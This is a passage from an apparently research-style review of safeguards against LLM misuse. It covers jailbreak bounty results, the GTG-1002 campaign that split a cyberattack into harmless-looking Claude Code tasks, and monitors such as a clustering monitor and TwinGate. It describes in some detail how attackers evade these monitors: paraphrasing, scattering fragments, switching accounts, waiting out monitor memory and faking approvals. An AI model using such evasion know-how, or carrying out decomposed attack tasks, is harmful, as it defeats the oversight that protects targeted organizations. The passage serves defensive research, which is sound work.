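Anthropic tested each version through a bounty program that paid outsiders for successful attacks, with a top prize of $25,000 to $35,000. Participants had to find one strategy to get the model to answer eight questions about weapons. Language models graded each answer against a checklist, and an answer counted if it scored at least half as high as an answer from a model without safeguards. An attack that got more than five of the eight answers was a "high-risk vulnerability."

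| Version | Attempts | High-risk vulnerabilities | Per 1,000 attempts | Computing cost | Share of real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 0.0187 | 100% | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 0.0089 | 150% | 0.038% |
| Two-stage classifiers | 569,000 | 5 | 0.0088 | 27.8% | 0.036% |
| Final version, with probe | 198,000 | 1 | 0.0051 | 3.5% | 0.050% |

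Testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final version and found one vulnerability, which took 30 hours to find. No attack got sufficiently detailed answers to all eight questions. Four attacks had done so against the separate classifiers, after 27 hours on average.

The single vulnerability found in 198,000 attempts is weak evidence of the final version's vulnerability rate. If that version were as weak as the oldest one, we would expect three or four vulnerabilities, with about a one-in-eight chance of finding one or none. The case for reading both sides of the exchange is stronger when we pool the three newer versions, which had eight vulnerabilities in 993,000 attempts, compared with 13 in 695,000 for the oldest. But the versions protected different Claude models, and Anthropic changed the program for the last two. It replaced four of the eight questions, raised the top prize, and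 gave testers sample questions with their grading checklists. Those changes probably made the testers more effective, so they don't explain the improvement.

The number of attempts is also an odd denominator for the vulnerability rate. The testers averaged about 114 attempts an hour on the final version, so they probably scripted many of them. A thousand nearly identical failed attempts would lower the rate without making the system any safer.

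Results also depend on who does the testing. Nobody in the bounty program found an attack on the two-stage version that got answers to all eight questions. Experts outside the program did find universal jailbreaks, which work on most questions in a domain, although Cunningham and colleagues note that this took substantial effort and automated tools. The final version withstood an adaptive test that Anthropic organized and outsiders carried out, but the paper reports no comparable expert effort against it.

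### Harmless users who ask for the same things

The final version had a refusal rate of 0.05% on a month of Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic from December 2025. The 2025 system's rate was 0.38%, but the team's own implementation of that design refused only 0.073%, so most of the drop came before the changes described here. The final version refuses slightly more than the two versions before it.

All of these rates count queries on every subject, and very few queries concern weapons. The burden falls on people with legitimate scientific questions. The team found that the probe flagged more of these questions than the external classifiers did, but the paper gives no figure for them.

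OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report on the company's most capable released model, contains some more direct evidence. SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks, tested whether the model and its safeguards refuse dangerous requests and answer harmless ones. Astra refused 82.9% of the requests SecureBio thought it should refuse, up from 66.2% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. It also refused 4.7% of the harmless requests, up from 1%.

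Cybersecurity is an even clearer case of matched benign requests. A security engineer may need a working demonstration of an exploit to judge how serious a flaw is, and an attacker wants the same demonstration. In OpenAI's test of defensive tasks, Astra completed 2.4% with standard access and 92% with Daybreak Blue, a form of access for vetted defenders. OpenAI checks who the user is because the request alone often doesn't show whether it comes from a defender or an attacker. This gives attackers a reason to take over vetted users' accounts, and OpenAI plans for compromised trusted identities.

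### Tests with persistent attackers

OpenAI's threat model for Astra covers decomposition attacks, in which a user combines individually permissible steps "across sessions, accounts, products, and tools" into a harmful workflow. But the published tests focus on more direct attacks.

In one test, automated attackers talk to the model over several turns and adjust their strategy to its answers. The model passes only if it gives no unsafe help in any of n attempts, which is a demanding standard when n is large. OpenAI reports that Astra did better than earlier models against attackers it had not been trained against. The test covers the model without the deployed product's safeguards, so it doesn't measure the monitors.

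A second test used a fixed set of adversarial prompts. Astra refused between 91.5% and 98.3% of them, depending on the category, while GPT-5.6 Sol refused between 5.8% and 59%. The comparison gives Astra an advantage, because the attackers that wrote the prompts were instructed to get past earlier models, and Jain and colleagues found that attacks can transfer poorly. To test generalization, OpenAI took half the prompts from an attacker whose output it had not used in training.

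In the deployed product, a fast classifier picks out messages about biology, chemistry or cybersecurity, and a second model, trained to reason about OpenAI's rules, blocks high-risk replies. In some higher-risk uses, another classifier reads the model's activations and can pause a reply midway until a separate check clears it. An account's history, such as repeated attempts to chain exploits, can also lead to a stricter setting, a review or a ban. For users it considers high-risk, OpenAI also gives its monitors more context and makes the model refuse more.

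OpenAI also tested the model and its safeguards together. Its own testers could read the model's hidden reasoning and the internal safeguard policies. One part of the automated search used about 200,000 hours on A100-equivalent chips. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* reports over 700,000 hours for the previous generation, though the two figures may not cover the same work. Previously known cyber jailbreaks and systematic variations on them produced no working exploits on OpenAI's benchmark. New searches found further jailbreaks, which OpenAI then addressed.

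Four private companies also tested Astra's safeguards and could see at which stage a request was blocked. None found a jailbreak that unlocked forbidden behavior while leaving the model's abilities largely intact, a better result than most defenses in the research literature have achieved. The safeguards are still difficult to judge, because OpenAI's card does not report an attack success rate (ASR) alongside this result, and because they block most legitimate requests for exploits under standard access.

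Anthropic's recent system cards contain less about long conversations. Anthropic describes the multi-turn behavior of Claude Opus 5 (July 2026) as similar to that of its predecessor, Opus 4.8. Safety instructions in the system prompt improved Opus 5's handling of harmful requests in both single-turn and multi-turn tests, whereas such prompts did little against multi-turn attacks on Lowet and Kurzeja's small models. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5*, the product switches to the less capable Opus 4.8 when the classifiers detect a cyber request, so a wrongly flagged user gets a somewhat worse answer instead of none.

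### Outside testing by the AI Security Institute

For certain kinds of request, experts at the UK government's AI Security Institute needed 40 times as much effort to jailbreak one model as another released six months earlier, according to the institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*. The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* describes this as an increase from minutes to several hours. The institute still found vulnerabilities in every system it tested.

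Safeguards have improved most where companies have invested most. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk published by the research organization FAR.AI, the speaker from the institute's red team said that one model took about five hours to jailbreak on requests for biological misuse and about ten minutes on other harmful subjects. A strong result on biological misuse therefore isn't evidence that the same product can withstand attacks on other subjects.

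The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that in 2026, testers at the AI Security Institute found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5's cyber safeguards after six hours of work. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that the jailbreak also worked when the model acted as an agent over many turns. The security vendor Penligent, citing OpenAI's system card, reports that the institute found universal jailbreaks in every round of testing before the release of GPT-5.6. In February 2026, the institute also announced an automated technique that produces universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems.

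The institute broke the version of GPT-5.5's safeguards that it first tested. OpenAI later updated them, but a configuration problem kept the institute from checking how well the final version worked.

### A campaign split into harmless-looking tasks

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) gives a rare public account of a real decomposition attack. Anthropic detected the campaign in mid-September 2025 and attributed it to a Chinese state-sponsored group it calls GTG-1002. The group used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to target about 30 organizations and broke into a handful of them.

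The group's own software split each operation into small technical tasks and gave them to separate instances of Claude. Each task looked legitimate on its own. The operators also claimed to work for security firms running defensive tests, and real security firms request much the same work. The software tracked the whole operation and combined the results of many sessions, so each instance could do its task without information about the operation's purpose. Claude did an estimated 80% to 90% of the tactical work, and people stepped in mainly to approve major steps.

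Anthropic says it detected the campaign because of "the sustained nature of the attack." At its peak, the campaign made thousands of requests, several per second. Over the next ten days, Anthropic mapped the operation, banned accounts as it identified them, notified affected organizations and worked with the authorities. It then improved its cyber classifiers and began developing ways to detect autonomous attacks early and to investigate large, distributed operations. Research on linking requests across accounts also aims to help detect and investigate such attacks.

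The detection is some evidence that activity over time can reveal an attack whose individual steps look harmless. However, some break-ins succeeded before the group was detected, and the group had done little to hide how much activity it was generating. An attacker working at a human pace would presumably have been harder to notice, but would also have lost much of the speed that made the model useful.

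The report does not state how long the campaign ran before Anthropic noticed it, which signal alerted the company, or how many harmless customers triggered the same signal. Detecting one campaign also doesn't show how many others go unnoticed. GTG-1002 was not the only group misusing Claude, since an index entry for Anthropic's misuse report of September 2026 lists 37 labels for tracked groups.

### What red-teaming results leave open

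Anthropic raised the reward for attacks that worked on many questions and lowered it for narrower ones. This gave paid testers less reason to look for narrow attacks, so the program is less informative about an attacker who needs only one answer. A $35,000 prize is also small compared with what a state-sponsored group can spend.

The bounty program may, however, overstate how long a real attacker could keep trying, because it tests the classifiers without the account-level enforcement a product would have. Anthropic's count of attempts includes only participants whose requests the classifiers refused more than 5% of the time, about a hundred times the rate in ordinary traffic. An ordinary account with that refusal rate would probably attract a review.

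Testing time is also limited. In 1,736 hours of testing the final version of Constitutional Classifiers++, nobody found an attack that got all eight questions answered. If such attacks turned up at a constant rate of one per 580 hours, testers would still have a 5% chance of finding none in that time. Ten people could put in 580 hours in less than two weeks. The constant rate is a simplification, because skilled testers with good tools find attacks much faster than others, as the experts outside the bounty program showed.

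Companies also publish only part of what they know. OpenAI's account of Astra's safeguards summarizes an internal report and leaves out details that might help attackers. This is sensible, but it prevents outsiders from checking which attacks the testers tried or whether anyone spread requests over several accounts.

Finally, a company usually changes its safeguards after a test, so the published result describes a system that is no longer in use. OpenAI reproduces reported jailbreaks, applies a fix and tests again. Such a retest is only a fixed test and can miss new jailbreaks, which the search on Astra found even though the old ones no longer worked. Cunningham and colleagues found that bugs in the software around the classifier can also let attackers through, so a company needs to test the complete product again after each change.

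## Defenses that link requests across sessions

The software behind the GTG-1002 campaign gave each instance of Claude one small task, so no transcript contained the whole operation. A monitor that keeps a separate history for each session is unlikely to detect such an operation, because it has no record of the user's other chats.

A defense that keeps a separate running total of evidence for each session can miss an attack spread over several sessions. Suppose an attack produces 12 points of evidence and the alarm goes off at 3. An attacker who does everything in one session triggers the alarm a quarter of the way through. If she spreads the work evenly over five sessions, each total ends at 2.4 and the alarm never goes off. The defender could lower the threshold to 2, but she could then use seven sessions, and harmless users would trigger more false alarms. The employee could likewise ask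 her three questions about the northern office in three separate chats.

To keep the evidence together, published defenses pool requests from one account, from similar transcripts or from all traffic.

### A benchmark for covert misuse

*Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse* (Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues, 2025) tests what a defender gains from an account's history. Its benchmark, Benchmarks for Stateful Defenses (BSD), assumes an attacker with two models: a weak open one that refuses nothing and a strong commercial one that refuses harmful requests. The weak model splits a harmful task into harmless-looking questions, the strong model answers them, and the weak model combines the answers. The defender runs the strong model, can store everything an account has asked, and may block the account once the evidence points to misuse.

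The attacker's gain is the misuse uplift,

Δ(T) = r_attack(T) − r_weak(T),

where T is a set of harmful tasks, r_attack is the share she completes with the strong model's help, and r_weak is the share the weak model completes alone. This quantity is informative only for suitable tasks. If the weak model can already do a task, she has no reason to use the service. If the strong model does it on request, she has nothing to hide.

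The team therefore had GPT-4.1 rewrite questions from WMDP, a public multiple-choice test of hazardous knowledge, into more dangerous ones. They kept a question if several strong models willing to answer it agreed on the answer, a safety-trained Claude model refused it, and weak models got it wrong in at least four of five runs. About 1% of the candidates passed, leaving 50 biology questions. The team also made 15 cybersecurity questions. Some of the "correct" answers may be wrong, because they were set by agreement between models, and GPT-4.1 both wrote the questions and took part in the vote.

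Splitting the questions worked best against the models that refused most. GPT-5 answered 1.3% of the biology questions correctly when asked directly. By splitting them, the attacker got about 51% right with GPT-5's help, while the best jailbreak method got 19% and blind guessing would get about 25%. The gain also depends on the attacker's own model. GPT-5's help added nothing for an attacker using the open model Qwen3-235B, which answered 73% of the questions alone.

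### Single prompts and whole accounts

Brown and colleagues tested whether detectors could tell the pieces of BSD questions from the pieces of ordinary WMDP questions, which the strong models answer without objection. Both sets sound innocent and cover similar subjects. Llama Guard 3 did only slightly better than guessing, with an area under the curve (AUC) of 0.60, compared with 0.71 on jailbreak prompts. Fine-tuning it on a fifth of the data from the same attacks raised these figures to 0.76 and 0.89.

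Brown and colleagues then moved from judging prompts to judging accounts. An attacker can easily hide harmful requests among harmless ones if a monitor reads only the latest requests, so their monitor scores every request separately and keeps the 30 most suspicious from the account's whole history. A language model reads these 30 requests and labels the account harmful or harmless.

| Detector | AUC, judging single prompts | AUC, judging the account's buffer |
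|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3, fine-tuned | 0.76 | 0.79 |
| Llama-3-70B | 0.71 | 0.86 |

Like the maximum in the earlier comparison of averages and maxima, the buffer lets a harmless request displace a harmful one only if the harmless one looks more suspicious. But this happens often in a decomposition attack. An AUC of 0.76 means that a typical harmful piece scores below 24% of the harmless requests. In an account with four harmful requests and 396 harmless ones on similar subjects, about 95 harmless requests would outrank a typical harmful one, and the buffer holds only 30.

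Brown and colleagues tested dilution by lowering the share of harmful requests from one in ten to one in 4,000. With the threshold set to catch 90% of attackers, the buffer's precision stayed between 13% and 19%, so more than four in five alarms were false at every level. The precision of the detector for single prompts fell from 16% to almost zero, but much of that drop occurred because harmful prompts became rarer. The buffer's steady precision does not by itself show that it withstands dilution, because a detector that flagged nearly every account would be just as steady.

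The false positive rates reported beside these figures always equal one minus the precision, so they are probably the share of alarms that were false, not the share of harmless accounts the detector flagged. Either way, no service could block accounts based on these alarms. The team concedes that an attacker who adds harmless requests can still raise false positives considerably for every classifier they tried. The buffer failed in this test even though the attacker used only one account.

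An attacker who switches accounts would escape this defense. Brown and colleagues answer that new accounts take money and effort, that payment providers may check identities, and that frequent switching may itself look unusual. They also cite Anthropic's account bans during the GTG-1002 campaign as evidence that account-level enforcement is feasible, though they note that Anthropic does not describe how the group spread its activity across identities. These arguments are reasonable, but Brown and colleagues did not test any of them.

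### Grouping transcripts from different accounts

A 2026 monitor by Brown and colleagues, who include some of the same researchers, can also use evidence spread across several accounts. To test it, they built an attack in which a weak model plans a hacking exercise and delegates disguised parts of it to GPT-5.2 through separate accounts. A standard monitor, which reads one transcript at a time, caught this attack about a fifth as often as earlier attacks that stayed within one context.

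The new monitor relies on the parts of one attack having something in common, because they serve the same goal. It handles each new request as follows:

1. A small model, GPT-4.1-mini, scores the transcript so far for suspicion, from 0 to 1.
2. The monitor computes an embedding of the transcript and compares it with the average of each existing cluster of transcripts.
3. The transcript joins the nearest cluster if it is similar enough, and otherwise starts a new one.
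4. If the transcript is suspicious, or if its cluster has gathered enough evidence from several sessions, a language model reads the cluster's most suspicious transcripts together and allows or refuses the request.

A cluster has enough evidence for a review when its k highest scores add up to more than a threshold and each of them is above a minimum. For example, if k is 3, the minimum is 0.4 and the threshold is 1.2, three transcripts that score 0.45 each add up to 1.35 and trigger a review, even if the monitor would ignore a single score below 0.8. The reviewing model is instructed to treat similar steps in different sessions as stronger evidence than repetition within one session.

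Comparing each request with cluster averages instead of every stored transcript avoids most of the computation. The added delay was negligible for about 99% of requests because the compute-intensive review is rarely needed.

The team hid attacks among ten or 100 times as many harmless conversations and counted the campaigns in which the monitor refused at least one harmful request:

| Harmless conversations per harmful one | Monitor | Campaigns caught | Harmless conversations refused |
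|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Standard | 75.0% | 2.72% |
| 10 | Clustering | 81.1% to 87.2% | 2.35% to 3.09% |
| 100 | Standard | 55% | 1.47% |
| 100 | Clustering | 65.8% | 1.47% |
| 100 | Standard | 85.0% | 9.01% |
| 100 | Clustering | 85.0% | 4.30% |

Clustering helps at both traffic levels. With 100 times as much harmless traffic, it also shortened delays from the average to the worst case. By the team's main measure of slow detections, the attacker completed 25.4 harmful steps before being stopped, compared with 37.2 under the standard monitor. But the gains are modest, and the false alarms would be hard to tolerate. In one of the team's streams, which contained 27,200 harmless conversations, a false-alarm rate of 1.47% would mean refusing something in about 400 of them.

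The definition of a caught campaign is also generous. An attacker who has one request blocked can rephrase it or send it from another account, so a campaign that counts as caught may still succeed. The harmless traffic came from public records of coding agents and web assistants doing ordinary work, and included few if any requests for the kind of security work the attackers wanted. The false positive rate therefore doesn't measure how often the defense flags benign requests that resemble the attackers'. A firm whose engineers all test the same product for flaws, each from a separate account, might look much like a distributed attack.

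### Two months of attacks with full access

Six testers, some of whom wrote the paper, then attacked successive versions of the monitor for two months. They made over 100,000 attempts in 2,985 sessions under 1,159 user names. They could read each transcript's suspicion score and cluster, and could clear the monitor's memory, which an outsider couldn't do.

They found two weaknesses. Superficial changes, such as different names and vocabulary, could scatter one attack over several neighboring clusters and delay the review. Ambiguous transcripts could also stay in a cluster's memory for too long, causing many false alarms. Brown and colleagues responded by comparing each request with a group of related clusters, removing duplicates, and showing the reviewing model only the most suspicious transcripts.

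Unexpectedly, the monitor also caught ordinary jailbreaks more often as related activity built up in other sessions, because the testers kept reusing variants of the same attack, even under new user names. A monitor limited to one session would have missed most of this evidence. More activity within one conversation improved detection only up to a few thousand words.

The monitor caught 82% of 644 sessions in which testers tried to mislead the reviewing model with fake approvals, and all 29 in which they split a task within one conversation. Brown and colleagues give no such count for attacks spread over several accounts, the kind they designed the monitor to catch. The monitor also changed during the exercise, so these counts don't measure the final version. They acknowledge that an attacker who works hard at disguise can still hide evidence and complete part of a task. The monitor therefore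 offers partial protection, but it would need a low attack success rate (ASR) to count as having held.

### TwinGate and anonymous traffic

Clustering by content works only if the parts of an attack resemble each other. The employee's questions all mention the northern office, but she could instead ask how much notice commercial leases require, which movers work in the town, and how companies usually announce closures. An ordinary embedding would place these questions far apart. Sun and colleagues designed TwinGate for this case.

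The assumed traffic is anonymous and mixed, and any number of strangers' requests may come between two fragments of an attack. Each fragment passes an ordinary safety filter, and the fragments can be sent in any order. The defense must judge each request using only that request's text and the requests before it.

TwinGate computes two vectors for every request. A frozen standard embedding model produces a semantic vector *s* that reflects the request's literal meaning. A second encoder, trained for TwinGate, produces an intent vector *z* that should be similar for fragments of the same harmful plan. All vectors have length 1, so the dot product of two of them is their cosine similarity.

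The training data contain 8,681 harmful goals from four public benchmarks. An automated attack program used three language models to split each goal into fragments, and the team kept a split only if the combined answers got the highest harm rating. The same models also split 250,625 harmless tasks, so that the encoder could not learn to recognize their writing style instead of the harm. The data also include 603,842 standalone harmless requests. The team divided the data by goal, so the test goals were new to the encoder.

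### The contrastive loss

Contrastive training moves some pairs of vectors closer together and others apart. For a harmful request i in a training batch, the loss is

L_i = −(1/|P(i)|) · Σ_p log [ exp(z_i · z_p / τ) / Σ_j exp(z_i · z_j / τ) ].

P(i) is the set of other requests in the batch that serve the same harmful goal as request i, and p runs over this set. The index j runs over every request in the batch except i, whether harmful or harmless. The temperature τ controls how strongly differences in similarity count.

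The fraction in brackets is large when request i is much more similar to its partner p than to the rest of the batch. Suppose τ = 0.2 and the batch contains only i, p and one harmless request. If p and the harmless request both have a similarity of 0.5 to i, the fraction is one half and the loss is about 0.69. If training raises p's similarity to 0.9 and lowers the harmless request's to 0.1, the fraction rises to 0.98 and the loss falls to about 0.02.

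The total loss averages L_i over the harmful requests only, which is why Sun and colleagues call the method asymmetric. Harmless requests appear in the denominator, where they push harmful ones away, but the loss never pulls them toward each other. When the team trained a symmetric version that also grouped harmless requests, performance collapsed. Harmless requests need to stay spread out because, in operation, TwinGate blocks a request if its intent vector is close to an earlier one.

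Fragments of one plan may have almost nothing in common, which makes it hard to draw them together directly. The training set therefore also contains each complete harmful request, with the same label as its fragments. If training brings two fragments to within 20 degrees of the complete request, they are at most 40 degrees apart, a cosine similarity of at least 0.77. TwinGate did substantially worse when trained without the complete requests. The test traffic never included complete requests, since an attacker who splits a request doesn't send it whole.

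### The decision in two stages

For each new request at time t, TwinGate computes its highest similarity to any earlier request in each of the two spaces:

m_sem = max_j (s_t · s_j) and m_int = max_j (z_t · z_j).

If m_sem is above a threshold τ_sem, someone has already asked practically the same thing, and TwinGate repeats its earlier decision. Otherwise it blocks the request if m_int is above a second threshold, τ_int. It then stores both vectors and the decision.

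The frozen encoder is meant to keep TwinGate from blocking popular questions. Thousands of people may ask for the same recipe, and their intent vectors would be almost identical, so without this first stage TwinGate would block nearly all of these requests. However, the rule also repeats wrong decisions. If TwinGate blocks a harmless question because it resembles a fragment, it will also refuse everyone who later asks it in nearly the same words. Sun and colleagues removed repeated requests from their test data, so their false positive rate doesn't include this effect.

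TwinGate's second stage checks whether two requests look like parts of the same plan, whoever sent them, but not whether either request is harmful. The first request in an attack usually passes because there is no earlier related request to match it with. On a test set with one attack per goal, the first block came at request 2.65 on average, after the attacker had received between one and two answers.

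The team also tried requiring two or three similar earlier requests before blocking a request. Recall, the share of attacks in which TwinGate blocked at least one fragment, fell from 77% to 73% with two and to 51% with three. Waiting for more evidence usually makes a monitor more precise, but an attack split into only a few fragments is nearly finished by the time the monitor has enough evidence.

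### How many fragments can pass

Sun and colleagues derive a limit on how many fragments of one plan can get past the second stage. If a pair of fragments are both to pass, the angle between their intent vectors must be at least arccos(τ_int). Suppose that all useful fragments of the plan lie within an angle R_mal of the complete request. Only a limited number of points with that spacing fit into the region:

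n_max ≤ (2R_mal / arccos(τ_int))^d_int

The exponent d_int is the number of dimensions in which the fragments can vary. With R_mal at 30 degrees and τ_int at 0.94 (an angle of about 20 degrees), the ratio is 3, so the limit is nine fragments in two dimensions and 59,049 in ten.

The limit is therefore useful only if d_int is small, and the theorem doesn't give its size for the trained encoder. Even a limit of nine fragments would be plenty for a task that needs three answers. The training helps by making R_mal smaller. The formula also sets the limit slightly too low, because it ignores the edge of the region. In one dimension, four fragments fit in the example above, at −30, −10, 10 and 30 degrees, but the formula gives three. Adding 1 to the ratio would correct this. The count also leaves out fragments that get through the other way, by closely resembling a request that TwinGate has already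 allowed.

A companion result estimates how hard it is to find fragments that pass. If each earlier fragment rules out a share γ of the wordings that would still work, a random wording of the i-th fragment passes with probability (1 − γ)^(i−1). With γ at one half, the fifth fragment would take about 16 tries. This assumes that wordings are spread evenly over the region and that each earlier fragment rules out wordings independently, which is unlikely to be exactly true. The two results describe a plausible mechanism, but the evidence that TwinGate stops attackers comes from the experiments.

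### Results on mixed traffic

On the test stream, TwinGate blocked at least one fragment of more than 76% of the attacks, while wrongly blocking fewer than 0.2% of harmless requests. Llama Guard 3 and another single-request filter caught far fewer attacks at the same false positive rate. A monitor that reads a fixed window of recent requests, modeled on Yueh-Han and colleagues' work, caught a similar share of attacks but wrongly blocked more than 10% of harmless requests. The comparison puts the window monitor at a disadvantage, because its original version reads one user's requests, while the test stream mixes requests from different users.

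Performance barely fell when the team trained without fragments from one of the three splitting models and then tested on that model's fragments. This suggests that the encoder learned patterns that are not specific to one splitting model, although all the fragments came from the same attack program.

TwinGate is also fast, because its encoders are small and generate no text. On four graphics processors, it handled over 1,700 requests per second, compared with about 200 for the three competitors, and responded to 99% of requests in under 0.3 seconds. At that speed, with a false positive rate of 0.2%, it would wrongly block about three requests every second, or nearly 300,000 a day.

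### Attackers who know the design

Sun and colleagues then let the attack program work against a live version of TwinGate. The attacker had full knowledge of the design and, in the strongest test, a copy of the trained encoder:

| Attacker | ASR |
|---|---|
| No defense in place | 99% |
| Attack program unchanged | 9% |
| Every fragment paraphrased | 16% |
| Text optimized against the trained encoder | 18% |
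| Fragments mixed with harmless text (five arrangements) | 2% to 10% |

The recall of 76% implies an ASR of up to 24%, but the unchanged program achieved a lower ASR than that. Sun and colleagues explain that TwinGate also stores the program's many failed attempts, so later fragments have more earlier requests to resemble. This is some evidence that a defense with memory might have an advantage against an attacker who searches. More attempts didn't noticeably raise the ASR in any of these tests.

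Mixing in harmless text hardly helped the attacker. The team placed one fragment beside one harmless request, or filled the rest of the available context with harmless text, with the fragment at the beginning, the end or a random place. The highest ASR was 10%, about the same as without mixing, and the false positive rate stayed between 0.19% and 0.24%.

The TwinGate evaluation also included an attacker who tries to get harmless users blocked by filling the system's memory with altered requests. Even when this attacker knew exactly what harmless users were about to ask, the false positive rate stayed at about 0.2%. The alterations moved the stored vectors too far from the genuine requests to affect them.

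These are strong tests by the standards of this field, because the attacker could optimize directly against the defense. But the defense's developers ran them themselves, using the same attack program that had produced the training data. An attack that splits tasks differently might produce fragments that the encoder doesn't recognize as related.

### How long the memory lasts

A defense that searches all traffic needs to store a lot of it. One 40 GB GPU held six million requests without slowing down, but at seven million the slowest responses took over 0.8 seconds. At 1,700 requests per second, six million requests are about an hour of traffic. An attacker could wait between fragments until the system no longer stores the earlier ones.

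To limit this problem, TwinGate merges similar stored requests into one representative vector when the memory is full, and keeps the vectors that requests have matched most recently. The team tested it with the fragments of each attack as far apart in the stream as possible. Performance held up when the memory was 25% of the size of the traffic, declined noticeably at 15%, and fell sharply at 10%.

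The relevant quantity is the traffic during the whole attack. A service that receives 1,700 requests per second gets about 147 million a day. A quarter of that is 37 million, which would take seven such processors for each of the two sets of vectors. If the attacker spreads her fragments over a month, the service would need about 30 times as many processors to keep the same ratio. Long storage also raises privacy concerns, as Sun and colleagues acknowledge.

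### Which harmless requests the tests used

The harmless traffic in TwinGate's tests came from general collections of programming exercises, writing tasks, questions and everyday conversation. The standalone requests came from CodeAlpaca, Dolly, LMSYS-Chat-1M, UltraChat and WizardLM, and the split tasks came from Stanford Alpaca, AlpacaEval and Magpie. The team removed near-duplicates and every request that its source or Llama Guard had marked as unsafe.

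This makes sense for estimating how often TwinGate would bother ordinary users. It also shows that the encoder doesn't confuse split harmless tasks with split harmful ones, which is a harder test than unrelated requests. But few of these users wanted what the attackers wanted, and the tests contain no deliberate group of chemists, nurses or security engineers asking for the same information as an attack fragment. In the earlier formula for the overall false positive rate, 0.2% is close to B, the rate for unrelated requests, and does not estimate M, the rate for matched benign requests.

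TwinGate's design makes M especially important. Suppose three facilities managers at different companies send questions on the same day. One asks about lease notice, another about movers and a third about closure announcements. TwinGate has no information about who will combine the answers, and if the encoder works as intended, it will place the managers' questions as close together as the employee's. The better the encoder recognizes the parts of a plan, the more often TwinGate will probably block people who each need one part for an honest purpose.

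TwinGate held up in its developers' own adaptive tests, with a false positive rate of about 0.2% on general traffic. A later retest by Sun and colleagues, with the same first author as the TwinGate paper, found that neither TwinGate nor a version of the clustering monitor kept its protection when harmless users asked for the same capabilities.

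## Limits when requests cannot be linked to one person

TwinGate's tests contained few harmless users who wanted the same things as the attackers. In *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* (August 2026), Sun and colleagues add such users and examine how well any defense can work when it can't link requests from the same person.

### Linkable groups and access coalitions

A linkable group is a set of requests that the service can connect, for example because they come from one account. An access coalition is a party that can combine all the answers it receives, such as one person with many accounts or several people who cooperate. Harm depends on what an access coalition can combine, but the service sees only linkable groups.

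A defense that keeps one history per account misses the employee's attack if she asks her three questions about the northern office from three accounts, because her one coalition is split across three linkable groups. It may also mistake ten colleagues for an attacker if they share an office account, since their requests form one linkable group even though they are ten coalitions that never exchange answers.

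In practice, one party's requests can be spread across many accounts and mixed with other people's. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*, some AI companies got access to Claude through resellers to train their own models on its answers. One reseller's network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed this traffic with requests from unrelated customers. When Anthropic banned an account, a new one replaced it. The Hacker News (2026) reported Anthropic's statement in February.

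As the opening section noted, a service may receive the same requests whether the employee controls all three accounts or they belong to strangers. Sun and colleagues prove that a defense that decides from the requests alone must then act identically in both cases, given the same random numbers if it uses any. If it ever allows all three questions from honest strangers, it also allows them from the employee, which allows the leak. No amount of computation helps, because the cases differ in what happens to the answers after they leave the service.

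The proof also covers anything the service calculates from the requests, such as candidate replies, activations, embeddings and suspicion scores. A monitor like TurnGate can detect that a reply supplies the last missing piece, but it can't determine from the reply whether the user already got the other pieces through other accounts. Reading replies may still be useful, since the defense can make an answer vaguer or withhold part of it. The proof doesn't apply to evidence from outside the requests, such as an identity check.

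### The cost of stopping a single attempt

To find the best result any defense could achieve, Sun and colleagues consider an ideal defender that has unlimited computing power, remembers every request, and knows which requests the service can link. It may even know which capability each request would provide. The only thing it does not know is who combines the answers.

The attacker asks for each piece of a task once. Harmless users also ask for these pieces, and their requests are called matched benign requests. Sun and colleagues assume that the defender cannot observe any difference between the attacker's request for a piece and the matched benign requests for it. They call this assumption role exchangeability.

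Suppose 40 honest colleagues ask about the northern office's lease, 25 about hiring and 10 about the equipment. To stop the employee, the defender only has to keep one answer from her, and the cheapest one to withhold is the answer about the equipment. Since her question looks like the other ten, the defender has to block all eleven to be sure. If it does so with a probability of one half, it stops her half the time and turns away five honest colleagues on average. The general result is

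ASR = max(0, 1 − B/D).

B is the expected number of matched benign requests that the defender blocks (a count, unlike the rate B in the opening section's formula). D is the number of requests from harmless users for the piece of each task that the fewest of them want, summed over all tasks. In the example, D is 10 and B is 5, so the ASR is 50%. With several tasks, the formula gives the ASR for the task that the attacker is most likely to complete.

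Under these assumptions, no defender can do better than the formula's value, because a rule that blocks the attacker's request for a piece with a certain probability must block each matching harmless request with the same probability. A defender can achieve this value by picking the least wanted piece of every task and making one secret random choice to block either all requests for those pieces or none. If the defender instead made a separate random choice for each task, an attacker satisfied with any of 91 tasks would almost certainly complete at least one, though an attacker with a single goal would do no better than before.

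To illustrate the formula, Sun and colleagues used 91 tasks with 365 pieces in total and one matched benign request per piece. D is then 91. If the defender may block 1% of the matched requests, B is 3.65 and

ASR = 1 − 3.65/91 ≈ 96%.

To bring the attack success rate to zero, the defender has to block 91 of the 365 matched requests (24.93%). Each task has about four pieces, and the defender has to withhold one of them from everybody.

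With the 11,393 matched requests that the team collected, D is 1,998. Blocking 1% of these requests leaves the ASR at about 94%, and reducing it to zero requires blocking 17.54%. A defender who wants to stop as many tasks as possible, rather than guard against all of them equally, can start with the tasks that have a piece few harmless users want. Stopping a quarter of the tasks this way requires blocking only 2.23% of the requests. The defender can also block fewer requests if several tasks need the same piece. When the team made 80% of the pieces shared, stopping every task required blocking 13.41% of the requests instead of 17.54%.

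The formula suggests that a defense can work well when at least one piece the attacker needs has almost no legitimate use. That may be true of some steps in making a weapon, but it is much less likely in cybersecurity, where defenders and attackers often need the same code.

### When the service recognizes its harmless users

The defender can do better if the assumption that attackers and harmless users look alike is false. Suppose the ten colleagues who ask about the equipment have shared one departmental account for years, while the employee asks from an account created this morning. The defender can then block the first request about equipment from any unfamiliar account. The departmental account causes at most one false alarm, however many questions the colleagues ask.

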